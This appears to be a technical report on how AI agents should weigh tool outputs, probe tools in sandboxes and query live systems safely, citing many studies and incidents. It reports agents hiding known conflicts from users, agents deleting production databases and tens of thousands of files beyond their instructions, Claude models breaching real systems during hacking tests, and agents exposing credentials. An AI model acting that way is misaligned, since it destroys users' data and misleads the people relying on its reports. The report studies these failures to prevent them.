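An agent is often right to believe a tool over its own memory, because real interpreters and search engines are usually correct. In their main test, Yang and colleagues corrupted the tool's output on every question, which an agent had no reason to expect.

Bayes' rule shows how much the tool's reliability matters. Suppose an agent recalls an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and a tool returns a different one. Assume that memory and the tool make errors independently, and that if both are wrong they give different answers. If the tool is right 99% of the time, there are three ways to get a disagreement:

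- Memory is right and the tool is wrong: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
- Memory is wrong and the tool is right: 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198
- Both are wrong: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

The total is 0.208, so the probability that the tool is right is 0.198 ÷ 0.208, or about 95%. The same calculation for a tool that is right 70% of the time gives a very different result:

| Given that they disagree | 99% reliable tool | 70% reliable tool |
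|---|---|---|
| The tool is right | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Memory is right | 3.8% | 54.5% |
| Neither is right | 1.0% | 13.6% |

Under these assumptions, the source that is more reliable on that kind of question is always more likely to be right, but its answer may still be too uncertain to act on. When memory disagrees with the 70% tool, memory is right only slightly more than half the time, so the agent should look for more evidence before doing anything that matters.

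The calculation also shows when an agent should not defer to a good tool. If the agent's memory of a fact is 99.9% reliable, as it might be for Laika, then memory is right in about 91% of disagreements with the 99% tool. But the agent needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. If it believes its memory is 80% reliable when it is really 60% reliable, it will choose memory over the 70% tool and be wrong more often than if it had followed the tool.

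Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar position. Claude can reasonably trust a "well-established programming tool unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. A Python interpreter is a well-established tool, so an agent should start by trusting it. But if the interpreter returns a negative number when raising one positive number to the power of another, the agent has clear evidence of a fault.

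The code-executor results are hard to interpret because the prompt included the instruction "use the tool to solve the problem", so an agent that replaced the output with its own arithmetic might have seemed to be disobeying. When the same wrong numbers came from the user instead, the adoption rate across six of the models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Yang and colleagues changed more than the source between these conditions, so the drop doesn't show that agents trust a number more just because a tool returned it. In the search test, where the prompt only mentioned that the tool was available, the source made little difference (75.4% from the tool, 77.4% from the user).

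Deferring to a tool can also be better than relying on the agent's own judgment even when the tool is poor. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen models a predictor that uses citation links to assign research papers to subject areas. The predictor was right on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how often papers linked by citation shared a subject. The 7B model agreed with the predictor 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. It scored 16% to 42% without any tool, so copying the predictor improved its results.

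The model's mistake was ignoring evidence about the predictor. In 83% of cases, it made only one of its six allowed calls, which returned the predicted subject. A separate call would have returned a score designed to flag papers the predictor was likely to get wrong.

Wang and Vemuri also report that an agent whose tool instead looked up the neighbors' known subjects scored 81% on the papers where the predictor scored 71%. They present this as a better option that the first agent left unused, but they tested the two tools separately, so an agent with the predictor couldn't have used the lookup. Choosing between the two would also have been hard, since even statistical rules built for the purpose, using the predictor's confidence and three other signals, recovered at most about a third of the possible gain.

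### Agents that notice the problem and carry on

Some agents gave a tool's wrong result as their answer even after reaching the right one in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible but wrong result in this way. The smaller Qwen3 thinking model had 355 such runs with the code executor. Its reasoning included a mention of a problem in 87.9% of them and the correct value in 73.0%. The larger model had 173 such runs, and its reasoning included a mention of a problem in 96.0% and the correct value in 64.2%.

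The share of runs that stated the correct value is more informative than the share labeled as mentioning a problem, because that label also covers comments on rounding and formatting. Stating the correct value still doesn't prove that the model believed it. The rates were mostly lower for GPT and Gemini models, but OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may omit such remarks.

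Users rarely learned of the conflict. Across search and code, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%. In a study by Varlamov and colleagues, annotators read 120 responses to incorrect tool returns and found none that acknowledged the disagreement.

Agents also keep using a source after judging it useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents eight actions to answer a question by searching a small set of paragraphs. In some runs, the search tool returned only paragraphs from unrelated questions. They asked each agent whether the latest result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that asking couldn't affect the run.

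The seven agents judged 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The original prompt left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which partly excuses this. But when Zhang and colleagues added both facts, the 7–8B models waited until the last action to answer. With the limit doubled, they answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, making about twice as many tool calls but getting no more answers right.

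A written rule telling the agent to answer after five useless tool results in a row worked only partly. The rule worked reliably when the harness enforced it by removing every option except answering after the fifth such result. With enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8% across six conditions, including some where the tool worked or recovered.

Forcing an answer from memory makes sense in a quiz, but could be dangerous for an agent that is about to change a database. The harness can instead disable the failing tool, forcing the agent to use another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a backup search tool. Two of the smaller models had been slow to switch to it on their own, and one had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Disabling the failing tool after five useless results got the two models tested to stop using it in response to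 the evidence.

### What prompts, labels and training change

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. One was to compare the tool's answer with what the agent knew, another was to run a substantively different check if the two conflicted, and the last was to report any unresolved conflict. The table shows how often the agent adopted the tool's answer when it was wrong, under each instruction.

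| Tool | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare lowered adoption the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also reduced accuracy with correct returns, from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. The instruction to verify had the best balance, lowering adoption with all three tools and leaving accuracy with correct returns almost unchanged. The gains were small, but the test made verification unusually difficult. The researchers edited follow-up searches to support the same wrong answer, and the code executor applied the same factor to every call for a given problem, so a second query couldn't return the correct answer. In practice, a second source will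 often be right when the first is wrong, so verification should help more.

Reliability labels had even less effect. Yang and colleagues labeled each wrong search result as having high or low reliability and told the models to consider the label. The models adopted the wrong result 74.9% of the time with the high label and 70.3% with the low one. In the Bayesian example, a fall in reliability from 99% to 70% reversed the decision, so a model that used the labels properly should have reacted far more strongly. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no statistically clear effect.

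Training on examples also did little. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good responses, made all three tested models less accurate when the search results were correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, lowered adoption in all three, but by at most 4.7 points, and that largest reduction came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy.

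Varlamov and colleagues had more success, but only with some models. They trained on cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. They counted a method as successful only if the model kept more of its correct answers without a detectable fall in how often it followed correct tools. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | SFT: correct answers kept | SFT: correct tools followed | DPO: correct answers kept | DPO: correct tools followed |
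|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | No clear change | +5.8 | No clear change |
| Gemma 2 9B | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | No clear change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No gain | +5.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mistral 7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Mistral's gain of 41.8 points shows why a test has to include correct tools, because the model had mostly learned to distrust tools in general. Its rate of abstaining when a tool returned an error also fell by 57.7 points. Llama and Gemma improved their judgment, but after SFT they still gave up a correct answer in roughly seven of ten conflicts with a wrong tool.

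Prompts had similar side effects. Asking Llama to assess which source was more likely to be right raised the share of correct answers it kept by 32 points, more than fine-tuning did. The same prompt also made Llama follow correct tools 9 points less often and abstain after tool errors 54 points less often. A prompt that allowed Llama to abstain and report the conflict cut its use of correct tools from 88% to 24%. Of the 20 combinations of a model with a prompt or training method, 19 reduced abstention when a tool failed or a question had no answer.

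A single sentence worked much better in Xu and Wu's study of instruction files, where it reversed most of the agents' choices. But that sentence named the source to follow, and no single sentence can do that for tool returns in general because the right source varies from case to case.

The models may already represent some of the information they need to judge a tool's answer. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations just after a return from the code executor, and it separated correct returns from wrong ones almost perfectly, even though the model had accepted both. Using this signal to change behavior was harder. A small adjustment to Qwen3-30B's activations reduced adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy when the return was wrong from 23% to 29%. A larger adjustment cut accuracy when the return was correct from 100% to 10%. In Gemma, even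 the small adjustment lowered accuracy when the return was wrong from 17% to 7%.

### Checking a return

Because neither training nor a general warning reliably produces good judgment, it is safer to give the agent specific checks. It can make them in this order and stop investigating once the answer is clear enough for the decision at hand:

1. **Is the return plausible?** This needs no tool call. One of the problems in Yang and colleagues' study asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. Since 2.5 to the power of 7 is about 610, the answer must be slightly above 7, and a return of 10.6 can't be right. This check also catches "11" as the name of a chancellor, but not Olaf Scholz.

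2. **Did the command run?** The agent should read the output as well as the exit status, because a command can report success after doing nothing, as the pyflow test command did. It should also treat every kind of error as a missing answer. In MemToC, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 89% of "service unavailable" errors but on only 43% of timeouts and permission errors.

3. **Was it the right environment?** For code, the agent can print the path of the interpreter, the working directory and the version of the library. For a search result, it can check the date and which release the page describes. A call with a known answer can also expose a faulty environment. In Yang and colleagues' code executor, printing the number 1 would have returned the factor that was corrupting every result.

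4. **Does an independent route agree?** Suppose a second 70% reliable tool returns the same value as the first in the Bayesian example, and two faulty tools would give the same wrong answer one time in ten. The probability that the value is right rises from 32% to about 92%. If the second tool shares the first one's fault, such as the same outdated index, their agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 32%. In the timeout case, timing a call to a test server is a more independent check than printing the function's signature again.

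5. **Has the agent disclosed the conflict?** The final reply should give both values, where each came from, which one the agent used and why. The agent should do this even when it is fairly sure, because the user may know something that settles the matter.

If the conflict remains and an error would be hard to undo, the agent should abstain before it acts. Agents are not yet good at this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks an agent should carry out with near-identical ones it should decline. The best of 17 models got both halves right in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't book the replacement.

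## Learning how a tool behaves by trying it in a sandbox

An agent can judge a tool's answer more easily if it knows what a normal answer looks like. Documentation often leaves this out, but the agent can learn it by calling the tool in a sandbox before a real task depends on it. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system that the agent can change and reset without outside effects.

### What documentation leaves out

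Documentation usually has more detail on how to call a tool than on what the call returns. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. All of the tools had a declared input format, but only 234 (13%) had a declared output format.

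The written description often doesn't fill this gap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers. They counted 3,093 cases where the description didn't explain the return value, 773 where it left out a side effect and 3,449 where it gave a parameter the wrong meaning. They used GPT-4o mini to find the mismatches, so the counts are rough.

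The missing details matter most when one call depends on another. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file service with two functions, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. The documentation lists both but doesn't show what a handle looks like. An agent trying to read `report.txt` might call `read("report.txt")` and get an error. It needs to call `open("report.txt")` first, find the handle in the response and pass that to `read`. The agent may work this out after an error or two, but if it doesn't save what it learned, it can make the same mistake in the next task.

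### Probe once, then reuse the responses

Lightweight Tool Probing, published in November 2026, has four stages:

1. **Probe once.** The model reads the documentation and proposes things to find out, such as what a call requires, what it changes and how to recover from an error. It then tries the tools in a fixed number of episodes, each starting from a freshly reset sandbox. It never sees the test tasks or their solutions.
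2. **Keep the raw responses.** Each record contains the tool's name, the exact call, the raw response and a short description by the model. The description only helps the harness find the record later. The agent gets the response itself, because a summary can drop field names, value formats or the shape of an identifier.
3. **Retrieve a few excerpts at each step.** Before each decision, the harness ranks the records for the available tools by how well their wording matches the conversation. It adds at most three responses to the prompt, with a total limit of 1,800 characters. It leaves out error responses so that the agent doesn't copy a failed call.
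4. **Take identifiers from the live system.** A note warns the agent that the values in the excerpts exist only in the sandbox. In the file example, the excerpt shows where `open` puts the handle in its response, but the agent still has to call `open` to get a handle that works.

To test the last stage, Mao and colleagues renamed every identifier in the records and ran Qwen3-8B on 200 file-system tasks. Accuracy changed by −0.5 points (95% interval −2.25 to +1.00). The model therefore seems to learn the structure of the responses rather than copy their values.

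### How much probing helps

The main test ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 800 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) that require an agent to chain calls over several turns. The model had 80 probing episodes, ten for each of eight groups of tools. The token figures below include preparation.

| Method | What it does | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Calls the tools directly | 41.75% | 1.00 |
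| Reflexion | Reviews a first attempt, then tries again | 35.88% | 2.17 |
| RSIAgent | Explores first, but also verifies calls in every task | 44.38% | 1.73 |
| Play2Prompt | Tries the tools and rewrites their documentation | 46.13% | 2.31 |
| EasyTool | Condenses the documentation without calling the tools | 48.38% | 2.02 |
| Gecko/GATS | Simulates calls and refines them before running them | 48.38% | 5.21 |
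| Lightweight Tool Probing | Supplies raw responses from the sandbox | 49.75% | 1.09 |

The method's lead over EasyTool and Gecko/GATS is not statistically significant, so its clear advantage over them is lower token use. EasyTool's result weakens the case that an agent has to see real responses. BFCL's documentation is fairly complete, and a clearer version of it helped about as much as probing did.

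Probing used 8.18 million tokens, about as many as 60 ordinary tasks. This adds little to the total for 800 tasks, but would roughly double token use for a team with only 60.

The eight-point gain is probably a slight overestimate. In three repeats with a new set of records, the average gain was 6.3 points, from 37.0% to 43.3%. The gain was 6.2 points on 400 tasks that the researchers wrote later, so it doesn't depend on the model having seen the benchmark in training. The excerpts may also do some harm. In the original run, 121 tasks went from failure to success and 58 from success to failure, though some of these changes would happen between any two runs.

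Other models gained less on BFCL. GLM-5.3 gained 4.5 points and Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.6, though both had started above 54%. On other benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.5 points in AppWorld's simulated apps, 5.2 in WorkBench's office tasks and 6.1 (three tasks out of 49) in ACEBench's agent tasks. Each model probed each environment for itself, so these results don't show that one set of records would work across models or environments.

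Mao and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. In these runs, the model solved 36.9% of tasks with no help.

| Version | Tasks solved | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.3% | 100% |
| Random choice of functions, with no goals | 43.1% | 83% |
| Records for only half the functions | 41.6% | 63% |
| 40 episodes across all eight tool groups | 41.0% | 55% |
| 40 episodes across four tool groups | 38.0% | 14% |
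| At most one excerpt per step | 41.3% | 59% |
| At most five excerpts per step | 42.4% | 74% |
| At most 600 characters per step | 39.3% | 31% |
| At most 3,600 characters per step | 43.3% | 86% |

Someone with a small budget should therefore try every group of tools a little rather than study a few in depth. How they choose what to try seems to matter less, since random probing still produced most of the gain.

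Training can replace some of the retrieval. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on successful runs of 127 tasks. When tested without excerpts, models trained on runs that included them scored 4 to 11 points higher than models trained on runs of the same tasks that didn't. Adding excerpts to the test lowered the accuracy of three of the four by 3 to 5 points. Once a model knows the tools, the extra text may mostly interfere. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) instead trains models to try out unfamiliar tools before starting the task.

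### Tools with almost no documentation

DRAFT (2024) and Play2Prompt (2025) had already used trials to improve tool documentation, but they tested each tool separately on invented queries, so they could miss how one call depends on another. An earlier paper, *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), had a model learn each new API through a series of trials, with a memory of its past successes and failures.

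Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, a benchmark from February, test whether agents can learn tools from real tasks instead. Some tools in the benchmark behave simply but have no useful documentation. Others, such as search engines, are hard to describe fully even for the people who built them. There are three environments:

- **BFCL-Opaque** has 150 simple tasks, such as looking up the weather. The researchers replaced the functions' names with labels such as `function_1` and removed some or all of their documentation.
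- **Chess** has the agent choose a tool to pick each move. In one version, four tools each play well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. In the other version, three tools play at different strengths.
- **BrowseComp Domains** has hard research questions and nine search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches everything.

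The method, ToolObserver, alternates between attempting tasks and rewriting the documentation. For chess and search, an editor model reads the agent's attempts in batches of ten, along with the correct answers or a score, and drafts a description of each tool from each batch. It then merges the drafts, keeping what several batches support. BFCL-Opaque has no training tasks, so the agent practices on the test task, revising the documentation up to ten times without seeing the answer, and then makes its final attempt.

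ToolObserver worked best in BFCL-Opaque. With no documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, which used 7.5 times as many tokens to explore. But ToolObserver had already practised on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that its descriptions would help with different ones. Practising on the real task is also safe only when the functions are harmless, because a trial call to a function that books flights could book a flight.

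GPT-5's results in the other two environments were weaker:

| Environment | Measure | Little documentation | ToolObserver | Correct documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, tools for different phases | Best tool chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, tools of different strengths | Best tool chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search, nine specialized tools | Questions answered correctly | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
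| Search, with a general tool added | Questions answered correctly | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

In the second row, the agent chose the best of the three tools 29.1% of the time, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. Hallinan and colleagues point out that the second-best tool is often good enough to win, and the agent's chess rating did rise from 1572 to 1756. With correct documentation, its rating was 2341.

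The rewritten descriptions help explain the gap. The opening tool plays a strong move when at least 28 pieces are on the board and a random legal move otherwise, but ToolObserver's description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where it plays at random. The descriptions of the three strength-based tools give each one a style, such as forcing play or careful defense, and never mention that one is simply stronger than the others. These descriptions look like plausible explanations that the editor model fitted to noisy results, although Hallinan and colleagues see them as evidence that the method learns when to use each tool.

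### Raw observations or rewritten documentation

The main danger of rewriting is producing a wrong description, like the one for the opening tool. An agent that sees only the description can't tell that the evidence behind it was weak. A raw response at least shows what the tool did on one occasion.

That doesn't make raw text better in general. Mao and colleagues compared different ways of presenting information from the same probing run, cutting each to the same length. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 800 BFCL tasks and Qwen3-8B on the 400 new ones.

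| Text added at each step | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Calls with their raw responses | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| The same calls without responses | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Records from other tools | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| Documentation the agent already had | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| A faithful summary of the records | 40.2% | Not tested |
| Usage instructions based on the records | 40.6% | Not tested |
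| Short notes written during probing | Not tested | 35.7% |

Removing the responses lowered performance by about 4 points with both models, so they clearly contribute something. But summaries and instructions that preserved the same observations worked as well as the raw text, so the main advantage of raw text is that it doesn't need rewriting. The short notes did much worse, probably because they left out details the agent needed. Repeating the existing documentation gave Qwen3-8B more than half the gain it got from raw responses, so some of the benefit may come from drawing the model's attention to the relevant tool.

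An agent can also lose information suddenly when it rewrites its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. In a single rewrite, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. The paper proposes storing notes as separate entries and editing only the ones that need to change.

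Raw records have the opposite weakness: they don't generalize. A record of one strong move by the opening tool doesn't reveal the 28-piece rule. The agent would need many records from different positions to see the pattern, and three excerpts per step might not be enough. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, found a similar problem when coding agents reused experience from other benchmarks. GPT-5 mini averaged 52.3% with no saved experience, 53.4% with raw traces of commands and output, and 56.0% with general insights. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, raw traces lowered the model's score from 31.5% to 27.0%.

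These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues because Mao's agents later used the same tools they had probed. A field name helps if the next task calls the same function but is otherwise a distraction. Raw responses therefore seem best for formats and identifiers, while a written rule is better for behavior that shows only across many calls.

An agent can keep both by storing each rule with the calls that support it and the conditions under which it held. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that a general insight has to preserve the assumptions behind it. In the file example, the agent would store the rule that `read` takes a handle from `open`, along with the two calls and the version of the service. If the rule later fails, the agent can check this evidence instead of guessing what the rule was based on.

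The agent can also test a rule before saving it. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a second agent wrote notes after each task and checked doubtful ones with read-only queries. On questions about a database that changed halfway through, the pass rate was 39% without notes, 70% with unchecked notes and 73% with checked ones. The difference between unchecked and checked notes is well within the margin of error, but the results with checked notes varied much less between runs.

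### What a sandbox cannot show

Lightweight Tool Probing needs a sandbox that resets before every episode. A coding agent can often make one from a container and a copy of the repository. Many outside services offer no sandbox, or only a test mode that returns fixed sample responses. The agent then has to rely on documentation or probe the production system, and probing production requires separate precautions. A partial copy can also be less isolated than it looks. If a test version of a shop still uses the company's real mail server, a trial order can send an email to a customer.

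Even a well-isolated sandbox can differ from production in ways that change what a tool returns:

- **Data.** A sandbox with 12 customers might return them all at once, while production returns the first 100 of 40,000 and a marker for the next page. An agent that had only seen the sandbox might report that the company has 100 customers.
- **Permissions.** The sandbox account may have administrator rights. In production, the same search could silently leave out records that the agent's account isn't allowed to see.
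- **Load.** In the timeout case, a sandbox server with little to do might answer in 50 milliseconds. Every call to `fetch` would succeed, and the agent would never discover the 10-second limit that makes the nightly job fail.

Mao and colleagues didn't measure these differences between sandbox and production, because they used the same benchmark tools for probing and testing. Whoever builds the sandbox can reduce the risk by giving it a realistic amount of data, an account with production's permissions and a few deliberately slow responses. The agent should also compare its first response from the live system with its saved record, and set the record aside if the fields differ. Providing the right record isn't enough, because agents often ignore what they have found.

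A frozen record can also become outdated. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls interface changes that invalidate saved usage examples "schema drift", and reports that agents' memory systems rarely track versions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) simulated renamed parameters, examples with old field names, and extra tools the task didn't need. In its main runs, a validator could detect 65 of the 67 failures these changes caused.

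A change in what the tool returns is harder to catch. If a service switches its timestamps from local time to UTC, the old call is still valid and the response has the same fields. Shi and colleagues found that most MCP tools don't declare an output format, so a validator often has nothing to compare the response with.

Mao and colleagues suggest repeating the ten episodes for any group of tools whose behavior changes, though they haven't tested this. Repeating them would use about as many tokens as six to eight ordinary tasks. Noticing the change is harder. One option is to store the service's version with each record and replay a few saved calls after every release, comparing values as well as field names. This gives a timely warning only if the sandbox receives the new release before production.

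## Querying a live system without damaging it

When neither documentation nor a sandbox can settle a fact, an agent has to query the live system. If it doesn't check, it may act on a false belief, but a command it runs to check may itself damage the system.

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files left behind by AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a copy of the model then tested whether the script was safe and wiped out 700 GB of Guillemot's data and a week's work. The script's safety was worth checking, but the agent checked it by running an actual deletion on a machine full of real files.

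### Three accidents

Three other accidents from 2026 are documented in more detail. The affected company and its supplier both published accounts of the first. The details of the other two come from Reddit posts by the affected developers, so they are allegations.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on April 24. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

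When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action, though this one fits the facts. Checking which environment used the volume would have shown that the guess was wrong. Railway's documentation would also have shown that the deletion was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a different deletion on April 13, a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that the call permanently deletes a volume. The 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made from the dashboard.

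The token authorized the request. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and agrees that the token covered the whole account. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says they existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They may mean different kinds of narrower token. The ones Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume.

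Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's post came out before then, so anyone who reads only the post will think three months of bookings were permanently lost.

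The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes how, in July, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds from the project's past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer wrote that this took less than ten minutes.

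The command was a probe, since its purpose was to show a difference. The agent may have wrongly thought that the address belonged to a disposable database, or that a comparison wouldn't write anything, but the accounts don't establish which. Comparing the address with the one in the site's production settings would have corrected the first mistake, and reading the documentation would have corrected the second. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) quotes the documentation's warning that using the main database as the shadow could delete all the data. Nothing stopped the command, because Prisma wipes the shadow database without requesting confirmation and the developer had given the agent write access to production.

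Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the lost data included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the project's outdated record of changes didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an alleged September case involving 48,218 live files, based on a Reddit post that no longer exists. In the fullest account, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but leads to a folder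 somewhere else, and these led to the live files.

According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files when only about 7,300 were meant to go. The agent had wrongly assumed that everything inside the mirror was a copy. It could have caught the mistake beforehand by listing the junctions or by counting the files, since the total was more than seven times what it should have expected.

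The agent had been told to leave the live files alone, but its account had permission to change them, so the instruction protected them only as long as the agent knew where they were. The script also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository, although Git could still list thousands of file names. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable, so version control on the same disk is no substitute for a backup.

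### A ladder of probes

An agent can reduce the risk by starting with the safest check that could settle the question. The question might be whether deleting a customer from a shop's database also deletes that customer's invoices.

| Probe | Example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Read the file that defines how invoices relate to customers | The live database may differ from the file |
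| Read configuration and metadata | List the deletion rules on the live invoices table | Configuration can contain passwords, and the shop's own code may delete invoices separately |
| Dry run | Have the shop's deletion tool print what it would remove | The tool may skip steps or write somewhere unexpected |
| Sandbox copy | Delete a customer in a restored copy | The copy may be out of date or still connected to a live service |
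| Read-only query | Search the live database for invoices whose customer no longer exists | The query can slow the shop or expose personal data |
| Reversible write | Delete a test customer in a transaction, then roll it back | A rollback doesn't recall an email or a request to another service |
| Irreversible write | Delete a real customer and see what happens | The invoices may be gone |

Here the second probe would probably be enough. If the live table has a rule that deletes invoices along with their customer, the agent has its answer without touching any records. If the table has no such rule, the agent still has to read the shop's code.

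This order is only a default, because a probe's risk depends on what the command does, not on its name. In July, a comparison command did more damage than querying every table would have. Before running an unfamiliar command on a live system, the agent should read its documentation, including the entry for each option it plans to use.

A sandbox is safe only if it is really isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. An agent can't always detect such an error, but it can read the sandbox's network settings and, before deleting anything, list the sandbox's links, which would have saved the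 48,218 files.

### How reading can do harm

Several of the probes in the table only read, but reading can still cause damage.

**Load and locks.** Counting the rows in a huge table can slow the service for everyone else. Reads can also block other work. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a running query holds a lock that prevents changes to the table's structure. If a developer tries to add a column during a slow query, the change has to wait and new queries on that table wait behind it, which can freeze part of a website. A time limit on the query prevents this, as does running it on a replica, a second copy of the database that receives every update.

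**Exposed secrets.** Anything the agent reads goes into its prompt and usually into a log. *SNARE* (2026) asked four coding agents only to migrate an old database to a new structure, and all four exposed production credentials. They could have passed the credentials to the program through environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts, without displaying them. An agent can check whether a password is set by printing the setting's name but not its value. A secret can also let an agent do things it otherwise couldn't. The PocketOS agent couldn't have deleted the volume without the token it found in a file.

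Some read operations also change the system. In IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail, the usual command for fetching an email marks it as read, so its owner may overlook it. The "peek" option avoids this. Opening a one-time login link uses it up. In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN` shows how the database would run a statement, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement to measure it, so using it on a deletion deletes the rows.

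Some dry runs check less than others. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers two kinds. The client version prints the change without sending it to the server, so it can't show whether the server would reject it. The server version runs the server's checks without saving the change. An agent that sees only the words "dry run" in the output can easily mistake the client version for the server version.

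### Including the damage in the calculation

Wang and colleagues' method for choosing between proceeding, verifying and abstaining gives the check a fixed cost, c. This report extends the method to include the damage the check might do. If the check has a probability q of causing a loss D, its expected cost is c + qD.

In the earlier example, the belief had a 10% chance of being wrong, the check was 95% reliable and carried a loss of 1, and abstaining carried a loss of 10. Verifying was the best choice when the loss from a wrong belief, θ, was between about 25 and 1,520. Now suppose the check also has a 1% chance of doing 500 units of damage. The expected loss from running it rises from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6, and the total expected loss from verifying rises from 2.4 + 0.005θ to 7.4 + 0.005θ. Verifying then beats proceeding (an expected loss of 0.1θ) only when θ is above about 78, and beats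 abstaining (a loss of 10) only when θ is below 520.

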